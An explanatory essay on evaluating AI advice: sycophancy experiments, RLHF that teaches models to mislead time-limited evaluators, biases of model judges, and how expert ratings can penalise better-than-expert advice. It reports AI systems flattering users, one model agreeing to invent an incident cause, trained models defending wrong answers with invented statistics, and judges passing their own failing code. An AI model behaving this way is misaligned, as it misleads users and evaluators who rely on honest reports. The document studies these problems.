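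In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate the novelty and probability of AI-generated hypotheses separately. They took research puzzles from the scientists' own recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 AI models propose hypotheses. Each scientist rated five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

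Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point they gave it for probability, 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. When they considered two hypotheses equally probable and feasible, they tended to prefer the more novel one, but they were reluctant to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably false. Hypotheses resembling a scientist's own work seemed less novel but more probable and feasible, and scientists were more willing to pursue them.

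These results suggest that raters like novelty but dislike ideas that conflict with their beliefs. They don't show that the scientists were wrong to prefer probable hypotheses, since nobody tested which ones were true. The preference was strongest in biology and medicine, and Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments are expensive in those fields, which makes risky ideas harder to pursue.

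The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They seem to have been reacting to the source of the ideas, like MYCIN's early raters, who knew they were judging a computer.

The study provides less evidence about hypotheses that directly contradict expectations, such as a claim that a widely expected effect does not exist, because the AI models rarely produced them. Only 0.8% of the human papers proposed such a hypothesis, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did when given the same puzzle.

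### Advice that flatters the person who asked

AI models can agree with users or praise them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Such flattery is more likely to raise scores from clients than scores from independent panels. A manager may be pleased when an AI system praises her plan, but an outside expert with no stake in the plan has less reason to be.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effects of sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model modified either to endorse their actions or to avoid endorsing them. Participants rated the quality of the flattering model's responses about 9% higher and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise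 or otherwise repair the relationship.

The other experiment used written scenarios in which most people thought the person asking for advice had behaved badly. Participants again rated the flattering response about 9% higher, although they were judging on behalf of an imaginary person. Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes with fairly low stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to business or government. A director about to spend millions may want to hear objections, but if she has staked her reputation on the plan, she may be even more pleased to hear that it is sound.

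Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether AI models would go along with a manager's mistakes by giving four models three flawed instructions. One defined 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a product meant to relieve global loneliness. Another was to move half of a company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level. The last was to invent a cause for an incident so that a customer could have a report within seven days.

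The models accepted the flawed instruction in five of the 12 cases and explicitly challenged it in six. In the remaining case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 identified the bottle target as a problem but tried to meet it anyway. DeepSeek 3.2 accepted all three instructions, including the one to invent a cause, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged all three.

Twelve responses are too few to rank the models, and one of the supposed flaws is debatable. Ozturk Birim and colleagues call the bottle target mathematically impossible, but a company could in principle replace its old bottle customers with new ones, so a model that accepted the target might have been making a business judgment. The researchers also did not ask managers which responses they preferred. They found that some models agree with questionable plans, and Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like agreement, but neither study tested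 whether managers rate strategic advice higher when it flatters them.

### Choosing the highest-rated plan

Rating errors matter more in best-of-n selection, where someone keeps only the highest-rated of n plans. Suppose each rating has two parts:

rating = quality + error

A plan can get a high rating because it is good or because the rater happened to overrate it. If quality and rating error are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance, each accounts on average for half of the top-rated plan's lead over the average plan.

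The table shows the results when plans have an average quality of 5, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of plans | Winner's average rating | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

Someone who picks the highest-rated of 100 plans can expect a better plan than someone who picks at random, but should expect its real lead to be only half as large as it appears. A rational rater makes the same correction when w is 0.5.

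The share of error can be larger. If one AI model writes all the plans and they are much alike, rating errors might have three times the variance of quality, and three-quarters of the winner's lead would then be error. If raters occasionally make mistakes far larger than a bell curve would predict, the winner of a very large search may owe its lead almost entirely to such a mistake.

Averaging over more raters would not help if they were all impressed by the same confident tone or familiar recommendation. An AI system that can write hundreds of versions of a memo may be able to vary the tone much more easily than it can improve the plan, so the highest-rated memo could be the best-written version of an ordinary idea.

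### Training on approval

Developers also train AI models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. This training changes the answers a model gives, unlike best-of-n selection, which only chooses among them, so the qualities that win approval become more common.

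In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. In trials before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

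Training can also encourage misleading language other than flattery. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds before and after such training: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the highest possible rating. On a test in which the model acted in a marketplace, all four became much more common. On a test of political neutrality, they rose by about 4% to 10%.

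Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a story answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. After training, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming test, and from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two versions of the story test.

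The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They contradicted themselves less often and cited evidence that looked more relevant. One model invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing with it.

Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The models in training received only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. They therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

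Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the information again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two experiments or ask people to judge the answers. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that they had withheld the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check everything either.

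The criticism makes the original experiment a poor guide to training on questions whose answers raters can check, but it may be a better guide to training on strategic advice. A reward model has to score a 30-year housing plan without access to the plan's outcome, just as the one in the experiment had to score answers without access to the story. It can learn which arguments raters find convincing, but it can't learn directly which plans succeed. The closest equivalent to giving it the full story would be to train it on older housing plans and what happened after cities adopted them.

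## AI models as judges of advice

The reward models used in training are one kind of model judge. More often, evaluators give a general-purpose AI model written instructions for rating advice. Its ratings can then replace experts' ratings in a benchmark, best-of-n selection or an organisation's routine checks on AI advice.

### From a prompt to thousands of ratings

The instructions usually give the judge a role, criteria and a scale. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models explain which types of business carry the most risk of fraud and disputed payments, then score one another's explanations. The researchers told each judge to act as a payments-risk expert and score each explanation from 0 to 10 on five criteria, such as accuracy and practical usefulness. A judge may score the same explanation differently each time, so each one scored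 every explanation ten times and the researchers averaged the scores.

Other prompts have the judge choose between two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave the judge six criteria, told it to ignore the answers' order and length, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict.

Evaluators then compare the judge's scores with people's on a sample. For *InsightPro* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those from a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43.

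If the match looks good enough, the judge rates everything else. This saves a lot of money. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 comparisons for five models released in 2026. By contrast, the experts for *EuroExec*, the test of executive decisions, needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question.

### What a match with experts implies

Suppose experts answer 100 two-option questions and get 80 right, and a judge agrees with them on 80 of the 100. On the 20 questions where they differ, the judge is right only if the experts are wrong, so its accuracy depends on how many of those 20 the experts got wrong.

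| Where the 20 differences fall | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All on questions the experts got right | 60% |
| 16 on questions they got right, 4 on questions they got wrong | 68% |
| All on questions the experts got wrong | 100% |

If the judge matches the experts at rate a and the experts are right at rate e, the judge's accuracy lies between |a + e − 1| and 1 − |a − e|.

The 68% in the middle row assumes that the judge differs from the experts equally often whether the experts are right or wrong, as it would if it copied their answers but slipped at random. Such a judge is easy to confuse with one that reaches its own answers and makes errors independent of the experts' errors. If an independent judge were right 80% of the time, it would match the experts on only 68% of questions. To match them on 80%, it would have to be right every time. Since no judge is perfect, an 80% match rate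 with experts who are right 80% of the time suggests that the judge shares some of their mistakes.

### Executive decisions

*EuroExec*, published in August 2026, shows how an AI judge can match experts better than they match one another. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. One question asks for a memo advising a German grocery chain whether to open 300 stores in Italy, enter a joint venture there or invest mainly in Germany. The experts also wrote a checklist of five to ten points for each question, and rewrote the questions until an AI model's answers met no more than 60% of the points on average. This took about 30 attempts per question.

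Two experts then graded each answer without knowing its source. An answer "solved" a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the general criteria and met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved the most questions (56.9%) and Mistral Large solved the fewest (18.4%). The authors also answered 33 of the questions themselves. Their answers solved 92.4% of those questions, compared with 39.4% for Fable 5, and graders ranked the authors' answers first 74% of the time.

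The design probably exaggerates this gap. The person who wrote each checklist also wrote the human answer, so it is unsurprising that the human answers met 94.9% of the points while Fable 5's met 54.8%. The difference was much smaller on the general criteria, where the human answers scored 4.33 and Fable 5's scored 4.04. The question set also included only questions on which an AI model did poorly. The blind rankings are better evidence that the human answers were better, although the graders had the checklists in front of them.

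The graders often disagreed. For example, one gave an AI-written memo on the grocery chain 5 out of 5 for practicality, and the other gave it 2. *EuroExec* also had another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fill in the same forms. The table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters ordered the answers.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
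|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| General criteria | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

One explanation is that averaging removes the differences between individual experts. Each expert's score combines an opinion shared with other experts, personal taste and careless mistakes. If taste and mistakes are independent across experts, and two experts' scores have a correlation of r, a judge that gave exactly the shared opinion would have a correlation of √r with each expert. The *EuroExec* experts' overall scores had a correlation of 0.29, so such a judge would reach about 0.54. A language model is trained on the writing of many people and may produce a nearly average opinion. It would then match individual experts well even if it added nothing to what they collectively know.

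*EuroExec* instead attributes this to the judge exaggerating the differences between models. The judge gave Fable 5 an average score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and gave Mistral Large 2.72, compared with their 3.04. Widening the gaps between scores can't by itself raise Kendall's tau, which depends only on their order. But a judge that detects large differences between models may rank them the same way on nearly every question, and that consistency can raise tau.

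Suppose model A gives better advice than model B on 90% of questions, and two experts each spot the better advice 80% of the time, with independent errors. The experts would agree with each other on 68% of questions, but a judge that always chose A without reading the advice would agree with each expert on 74%. That judge would be wrong whenever B's advice was better, which is when a manager who normally uses A would most need a warning.

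### AI-written research reports

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, found a similar pattern with AI-written research reports. An automated system ran experiments on 40 AI-generated ideas and completed 38 reports, which GPT-5.5 compared in pairs. To check its judgments, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI, with five judging each of ten pairs.

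GPT-5.5, the judge, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%), while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The judge's 68% is close to the best possible result, because the experts disagreed so often that even a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would have matched only 72% to 78% of their individual verdicts. GPT-5.5 chose the majority's favourite in eight of the ten pairs.

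If the experts were equally accurate and made independent errors, 58% agreement would mean that each was right 70% of the time. A judge whose errors were also independent would have to be right about 95% of the time to match them on 68% of verdicts. But if the judge and the experts were all impressed by the same polished writing, the judge's accuracy could be far lower. The match rates alone are consistent with a judge accuracy anywhere from 38% to 98%.

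These results make a good case for using an AI judge when the alternative is one busy expert. A funder who wants to know what experts in general would think of a report may learn more from GPT-5.5 than from a randomly chosen specialist, and can compare every report with many others at little cost. The case is weaker when experts have had time to confer. On TASTE, for example, the best model matched the labels much less often than the researchers did.

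### Generous judges

A model judge can rank advice much as experts do and still be too lenient. Wang and colleagues asked 26 payment-industry experts to score the five explanations of business risk, and the model judges' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, it will still pick the right winner, but some weak advice will score above a fixed pass mark.

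Wang and colleagues also checked the advice against four years of payment records. The experts rated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanations highest, and its risk levels matched the records best, with a rank correlation of 0.77. GPT-5.1's explanations came a close second with the experts, but its risk levels ranked fourth against the records, with a correlation of 0.56. Each correlation is based on only 15 types of business, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

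The gap was far larger on a Polish law exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI models on the qualifying exam for the tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a legal judgment, which the official examining committee marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the same judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

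| Author of the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three papers 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, because the papers cited irrelevant or non-existent articles or merely repeated those in the question. GPT-4o gave each of them 28. Its scores for style and language were much closer to the committee's. The committee members admitted that GPT-4.1's paper had looked professional to them too until they read it carefully.

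The two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.80, although GPT-4o would have passed three papers that the committee failed. Three papers are too few for the correlation to mean much, but they show that a model's marks can correlate well with human marks even when it passes work that should fail. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written appeal judgments, a model judge's scores had correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. That is better evidence that model judges can rank legal writing, but it doesn't show whether they can tell when all the texts are bad. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might notice more errors.

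Some studies of policy advice don't check the judge against people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested six models as potential advisers to Romanian legislators. The models read 15 legislative proposals and wrote a prediction of the justification accompanying each one. A model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the official memorandum. Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6, and three from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

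The higher-scoring models also wrote about twice as much, and length correlated with the closeness score at 0.56. Longer texts may have covered more of the official arguments, or the judge may have given longer texts higher scores regardless of content. The judge never gave a score below 3. The models did best on proposals that implemented European Union directives. They did worst on unusual proposals, such as funding for a particular religious institution, and invented plausible reasons for them.

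Even a perfect judge would have measured only how well the models reproduced the sponsors' stated reasons. A legislator deciding how to vote might care more about the reasons the sponsors left out.

### Position bias

A model judge may prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Evaluators can detect this position bias by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for judges released in 2026, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For two older models, the differences were 37 and 21.

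Some judges still show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of four judges' verdicts when they had to pick a winner. The summaries may have been harder to tell apart than the answers in the other study. Position bias also varies by judge. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), frontier and reasoning models had the least and small, cheap models the most.

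Artiles and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare each pair of reports in both orders, which cancels out a constant preference for one position. A verdict that reverses with the order also suggests that the judge can't identify the better answer. Such a verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy averages 50%. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts favoring the same answer in both orders matched the benchmark's answers only 60–69% of the time.

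Newer judges have other biases. All five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested too often rejected the better answer when it contained padding, whereas one of the older models had rewarded padding.

### Preference for a model's own answers

Judges may also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with computer programs, because running a program shows whether it works. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as having passed if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. On a benchmark of medical advice, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

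Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own wrong answers may come from ignorance rather than favouritism, since a model that could recognise a mistake might not have made it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test of whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more than it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from an equally capable model.

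Models also differ in how biased they are when scoring their own work. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own explanations more than 0.7 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs about 0.3 points below it. Hiding who wrote each explanation reduced these differences by about a quarter on average.

Labels can shift scores even when they name no model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections rather than written text, so writing style could not reveal the author. The judges did not favour their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. When the researchers labelled selections as the judge's own or another's, the judges' scores rose or fell with the label, even if it was false. An evaluator should therefore hide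 the source of advice and use a judge from a different company, as *EuroExec* did.

### Errors shared by adviser and judge

A judge from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the adviser. Suppose an adviser gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge would get 80 right. On 12 questions they give the same wrong answer, and on 8 the judge is wrong and the adviser right. If the judge approves answers that match its own, it will approve 62 right answers and 12 wrong ones, scoring the adviser at 74% instead of 70%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

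Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers with known labels. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

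equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The result for these three judges is 1.4. Some of their shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since good judges would all reject a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but they don't report the same check for the three leading ones. Those three made so few errors that a handful of bad labels would matter more.

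Judges can also share preferences that experts lack. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates AI-written literature reviews, two judges from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. Bao and colleagues had model judges rate the novelty of scientific hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, partly because the judges rated almost everything as fairly good.

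Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' preferences. It predicted new preferences better than the leading judges did, and better than one reviewer's preferences predicted another's. Such training can correct preferences that only AI models have, but it also teaches the judge any mistakes the scientists share.

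## Advice that is better than its raters

An adviser that avoided the errors experts share would give better advice than they do, but experts who compared its answers with their own would mark it down for disagreeing. How much this matters depends on how often experts share errors and whether anything besides their opinion can show them they were wrong.

### An argument in four premises

The worry that ratings penalise better advice rests on four premises:

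1. Raters reward advice that looks right to them.
2. On some questions the better advice looks wrong to them, even after they have studied it.
3. On those questions, an adviser's score falls as its advice improves.
4. No outcome arrives to correct the score.

If all four hold, an organisation that chooses advisers by their scores will sometimes replace a good adviser with a worse one and never find out.

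Raters almost by definition reward what looks right to them, but there are exceptions. A chess player may accept a computer's move that she doesn't understand, because computers have played better than any human for about twenty years. An adviser on 30-year housing plans has no comparable record, so a rater has little to go on except how the plan looks.

There is more disagreement about whether better advice can still look wrong after careful study. Many raters in the experiments above spent about ten minutes on each item, and more time might have corrected their mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of experts who had plenty of time and were still wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.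 They gave up this belief only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. In 1880, a panel of the best physicists would have given a low rating to a colleague who denied the aether.

People remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the far larger number who were wrong, so such examples can't show how often experts reject good advice. To test ways of supervising AI systems, Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that are easy for a specialist but hard for everyone else. Taking the specialist's answers as the truth, researchers could also use these experiments to count how often other people reject correct advice after studying it. The results would be a start, though they might not carry over to specialists judging an AI system that knows more than they do.

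### When a perfect adviser scores below an expert

The premise that scores fall as advice improves can be checked exactly for two-option questions. Suppose one expert's answers serve as the labels. On a fraction b of the questions, all the experts make the same error. On the rest, each expert is right with probability p > 1/2, independently of the others.

A perfect adviser is always right, so it matches the label only when the label is right:

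perfect adviser's score = (1 − b)p

A second expert matches the label on every question where the experts share an error. On the other questions, the two match when both are right or both are wrong:

second expert's score = (1 − b)(p² + (1 − p)²) + b

Suppose there are 100 questions, b is 20% and p is 80%. The labels are right on 64 questions, so the perfect adviser scores 64%. The second expert is also right on only 64% of the questions but scores 74%, because they match the label on all 20 shared errors and on about 54 of the other 80 questions.

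Comparing the two formulas shows that the perfect adviser ranks lower whenever

b / (1 − b) > (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at p = 75%, and b / (1 − b) exceeds 1/8 when b exceeds 1/9. So if experts share an error on more than one question in nine, a perfect adviser scores below a second expert, however accurate the experts are on the other questions.

An evaluator can reduce the effect of independent errors by using the majority answer of many experts as the label. The labels are then right on almost every question outside the shared errors, so the perfect adviser scores 1 − b and another expert scores (1 − b)p + b. The perfect adviser now ranks below the other expert when b / (1 − b) exceeds 1 − p. When b is small, this happens roughly when shared errors are more common than one expert's independent errors.

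The table shows the share of questions on which experts must share an error before a perfect adviser ranks below one of them.

| Experts' accuracy on other questions (p) | One expert's labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.4% | 28.6% |
| 75% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

Majority labels help most when individual experts are unreliable. When experts are right on 95% of the other questions, a second expert matches nearly all the labels on those questions, so a perfect adviser can do only slightly better.

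The calculation assumes that every expert makes every shared error, which is extreme. Suppose instead that one expert in five avoids each shared error, independently of the others. With one expert's labels and p at 80%, the threshold rises from 10.7% to 20%. A field with some dissent is therefore less likely to rank a perfect adviser below its own experts.

Using a majority vote does not stop an adviser that reproduces the experts' collective opinion from outscoring a perfect adviser. This mimic makes all the errors the experts share and no others. It outscores the perfect adviser by exactly b, the share of questions with a shared error, whether the labels come from one expert or from a majority, so one shared error in 100 questions is enough to put it ahead. A language model may match the experts' collective opinion more closely than any individual expert does.

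The same arithmetic applies to improvements in imperfect advisers. Suppose p is 80% and a new version of an AI adviser corrects a mistake on a question where the experts share no error. Its chance of matching the label rises from 20% to 80%, which adds 0.6 matches on average. If it corrects a mistake that all the experts share, it loses one match. A version that corrects ten mistakes of its own and five shared ones gives better advice on 15 questions out of 100, but its score rises by only about one point.

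Nobody can infer b from how often experts agree. In the earlier example of two experts who agree on 77% of questions, a perfect adviser would score 87% if the experts shared no errors, but only 58% if they shared an error on 28% of questions.

### What a score below chance can mean

An adviser that matches the experts' labels on fewer than half of two-option questions looks worse than a coin toss. This may be bad luck on a short test. If the test is long enough to rule out chance, the adviser must be responding to something that the experts judge the other way, such as a proposal's length, a consideration they were told to ignore, or a fact the experts have wrong.

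We can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations is right. Suppose an adviser matches 40% of the labels. Its accuracy is subject to the limits given earlier for a model judge's accuracy, which depend on how accurate the labels are.

| Accuracy of the labels | Possible accuracy of an adviser that matches 40% of them |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% to 60% |
| 50% | 10% to 90% |
| 40% | 20% to 100% |

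The adviser is mediocre at best if the labels are 80% accurate, but if they are 40% accurate, it could be perfect or wrong four times out of five. Middling accuracy is quite possible, since the panels predicting which of two AI research ideas would work were right on only 48.9% of pairs.

Reversing the adviser's choices would raise its score to 60% in every row of the table. This would improve the advice only if the experts had been right, so a developer who did it to raise the score could make the advice much worse.

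In most fields, disagreement with experts is still more likely to mean that the adviser is poor, because experts usually know something and there are many ways to be wrong. An evaluator can look for the cause by reading the cases where the adviser and the experts differ. On TASTE, for example, the best model seems to have lost points by rewarding proposals for answering the question, which its instructions had told it not to do. If the evaluator finds no such fault, they can then test the adviser on similar questions with known answers. A low score there would show that the adviser gets such questions wrong, which disagreement with experts alone can't show.

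### Human moves and winning moves

Board games provide a test of this arithmetic because computers play them better than people do and every game has a result. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used the moves people made in online chess games as labels. They sorted players into nine skill bands, took 10,000 games from each, and checked how often chess programs would have chosen the same moves.

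They first tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, each limited to a different search depth. With some exceptions, stronger versions matched people's moves more often than weaker ones did, even when the people were fairly weak players. Every version also matched strong players more often than weak ones. These results are good evidence against the idea that superhuman advice generally scores badly.

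But the highest agreement came from Maia, a program that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had trained on human games to imitate people. Maia chose its moves without searching ahead. It predicted human moves much better than Stockfish, and better than Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a similar split in the board game Go, where they could also see which program won. They trained two neural networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the moves of human experts, while the other started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. Rating the two by their agreement with experts would therefore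 have favored the weaker player.

The best-known example of a good move that looked wrong comes from AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

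A panel that rated Move 37 as soon as AlphaGo played it would probably have marked it down. Fan Hui, the European champion, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the stones already on the board. The Future of Life Institute quotes him calling it "so beautiful" and "not a human move". Move 37 is therefore good evidence that better advice can look wrong at first, but much weaker evidence that it still looks wrong after experts have studied it.

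A move's rarity also doesn't make it good, since most moves that people almost never play are bad. People can find good rare moves too. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match.

The result of one game is also weak evidence about any single move in it. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won, but it could have won in spite of the move. Its overall record is stronger evidence. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, and its self-taught successor then beat that version 100 games to 0. Results like these give a player reason to take the program's strange moves seriously before understanding them.

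### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Experts can also study a question for decades and still expect the wrong answer. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers with n rows and n columns) takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods use a smaller power of n, and the smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reached about 2.371.

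Many of them expected the true value to be 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the computer scientist Chris Umans admitted that this was partly wishful thinking: "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that fellow computer scientists often expressed "extreme confidence" in 2. Aaronson was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for it. Strassen was also sceptical, and when a colleague asked him whether an exponent of 2 was possible, he said no five times.

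On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how it works. The proof shows that one could use any method that beat 9/4 to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly. The network would eventually be smaller than the minimum size set by a separate result, so no such method can exist.

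OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the value of 9/4 does not depend on whether experts find this argument convincing. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean version, about 258,000 lines long, which passed two separate checking programs. Aaronson thinks people may need years to understand the recent AI proofs, but he already assumes they are correct.

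In 2021, a panel asked whether the exponent was 2 or more than 2 would probably have chosen 2, and an adviser that gave the right answer would have lost a point. The consequences could have been worse for advice about research. Suppose a funder had asked whether to support a search for faster methods or an attempt to prove that the exponent is above 2. Experts who thought the exponent was 2 would have considered such a proof impossible. Aaronson doubted that it was 2, but he could also have advised against the attempt, because he had never expected a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, one of the hardest problems in computer science.

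This case fits the argument better than move 37 does because the experts had years to think, and many still expected 2 until the proof appeared. But several knew their evidence was weak, and a benchmark could have recorded this by asking for probabilities. In an answer key that kept only each expert's first choice, Umans's hope would have counted as knowledge.

### What could settle a policy question

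In Go and in mathematics, people who rejected the better answer could learn they were wrong without first adopting the adviser's view. The rules of Go determine who wins, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. For policy, the closest equivalent is a randomised trial, in which a sceptic and a supporter can agree beforehand on what to count and then accept the result.

Trials need many people or places, and they can take far longer to give a clear answer, as the American housing-voucher experiment did. The premise that outcomes are unavailable is therefore false for a job-training programme with thousands of participants, often true for a housing plan before the council must decide, and nearly true for a treaty.

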